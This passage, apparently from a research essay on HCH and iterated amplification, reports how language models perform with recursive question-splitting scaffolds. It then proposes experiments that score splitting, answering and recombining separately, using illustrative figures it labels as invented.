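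A test with the newer GPT-5.2 gives a better idea of where the difficulty lies. The model attempted long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other, first directly, then with the recursive scaffold, and then with the scaffold and hints about how to split the problems.

| Subject | Directly (%) | Recursive scaffold (%) | Scaffold with hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
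| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

GPT-5.2 lost most of its ability in math and computer science when it had to choose its own splits. The hints restored that ability without changing the model, so the trouble was probably in splitting the problems rather than in answering the parts. This matches the split puzzles, where adding a few rules recovered much of the loss. The gains in logic and chess may come more from the programming environment than from the tree, because a program can search through moves.

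Models can also learn to split questions. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recordings of Qwen3-Coder using the scaffold. They concentrated on the top node's job, reasoning that answering a sub-question is much like answering any other question. The trained model's scores rose by a median of 28% across the four kinds of task in the first table, although it was trained on unrelated tasks. However, it learned by imitating a much larger model, which isn't available in iterated amplification.

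Some models split questions more than they should. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiment with other models including DeepSeek v3.2, found that a second layer of sub-questions often lowered accuracy. On one question comparing how common two labels were, DeepSeek v3.2 spent over twelve minutes writing out the results of its sub-questions and never gave its answer in the required form. In other runs, models kept launching new sub-questions to check answers they already had. A person in HCH could waste time this way too, but a careful one would presumably stop.

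### The best available proxy for HCH

Ought's Mosaic trees used human participants, which fits HCH because it is supposed to consist of careful people. But the participants differed from one another, they finished few questions, and researchers can't replace them with a stronger generation to see what improves. The best available proxy is a recursive language model that uses the same model at every node. Every node is then the same answerer and receives only its own question and the accompanying text, and researchers can swap in a new model without changing anything else. By this standard, Zhang and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-Coder are closer to HCH than their runs with GPT-5. They are still a proxy for a tree of models, and whether their results also apply to careful people depends on the arguments in the previous section.

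A decisive test would use fixed trees of sub-questions. Researchers could take several hundred long documents and have people who know them write a question about each, the correct answer, and a full set of sub-questions, each answerable from a few paragraphs. Some questions should contain a trap like the missing bridge, where the branches don't fit together. Three or more successive models from one family would each fill every node of the same trees, with the same limits on what each node can read and write. A single copy of each model would also answer the questions with the whole document and an equal budget.

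The researchers would need three further runs to score the skills separately:

- **Splitting.** The model writes its own sub-questions. People who have read the document answer them exactly as written, without adding facts that the model forgot to ask for, and one unchanging model combines the answers.
- **Answering.** The model answers the prepared sub-questions at the bottom of the tree.
- **Recombining.** The model gets the prepared sub-questions with their correct answers and has to answer the original question.

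The overall score could hide a lack of progress in one of these skills. Suppose each question has eight sub-questions that must all be answered correctly, and the older model gets each one right 95% of the time and the newer model 99%. These figures and the others in the table are invented, and the table assumes that the three skills fail independently.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
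| Splits the question well | 60% | 65% |
| Answers all eight parts correctly | 66% | 92% |
| Combines them correctly | 90% | 98% |
| Whole tree is right | 36% | 59% |

The tree has improved by 23 points, mostly because its nodes answer better. Even with perfect answering and recombining, the newer model's tree could not score above 65%. If real results looked like this over several generations, the people who blame the division of work would be right about the part that matters most for HCH. The optimists would be right if splitting improved as fast as answering and recombining.

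The same models should then go through iterated amplification. People would demonstrate how to split questions well on a small share of the documents, and each model would train on the answers its own tree produced. The researchers would hide the correct answers until scoring. Testing the trained nodes on unfamiliar kinds of documents would show whether they had learned to split questions in general or had memorized the splits that suit one kind. The researchers should also score the trained model's direct answers, because it may copy the tree's mistakes.

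Finally, for some of the questions, careful people should take the models' place at the nodes, with enough time to finish. If they noticed the incompatible branches and no generation of models did, the models' failures would be poor evidence against HCH. If the people missed them too, stronger models might not be enough to make the tree work.
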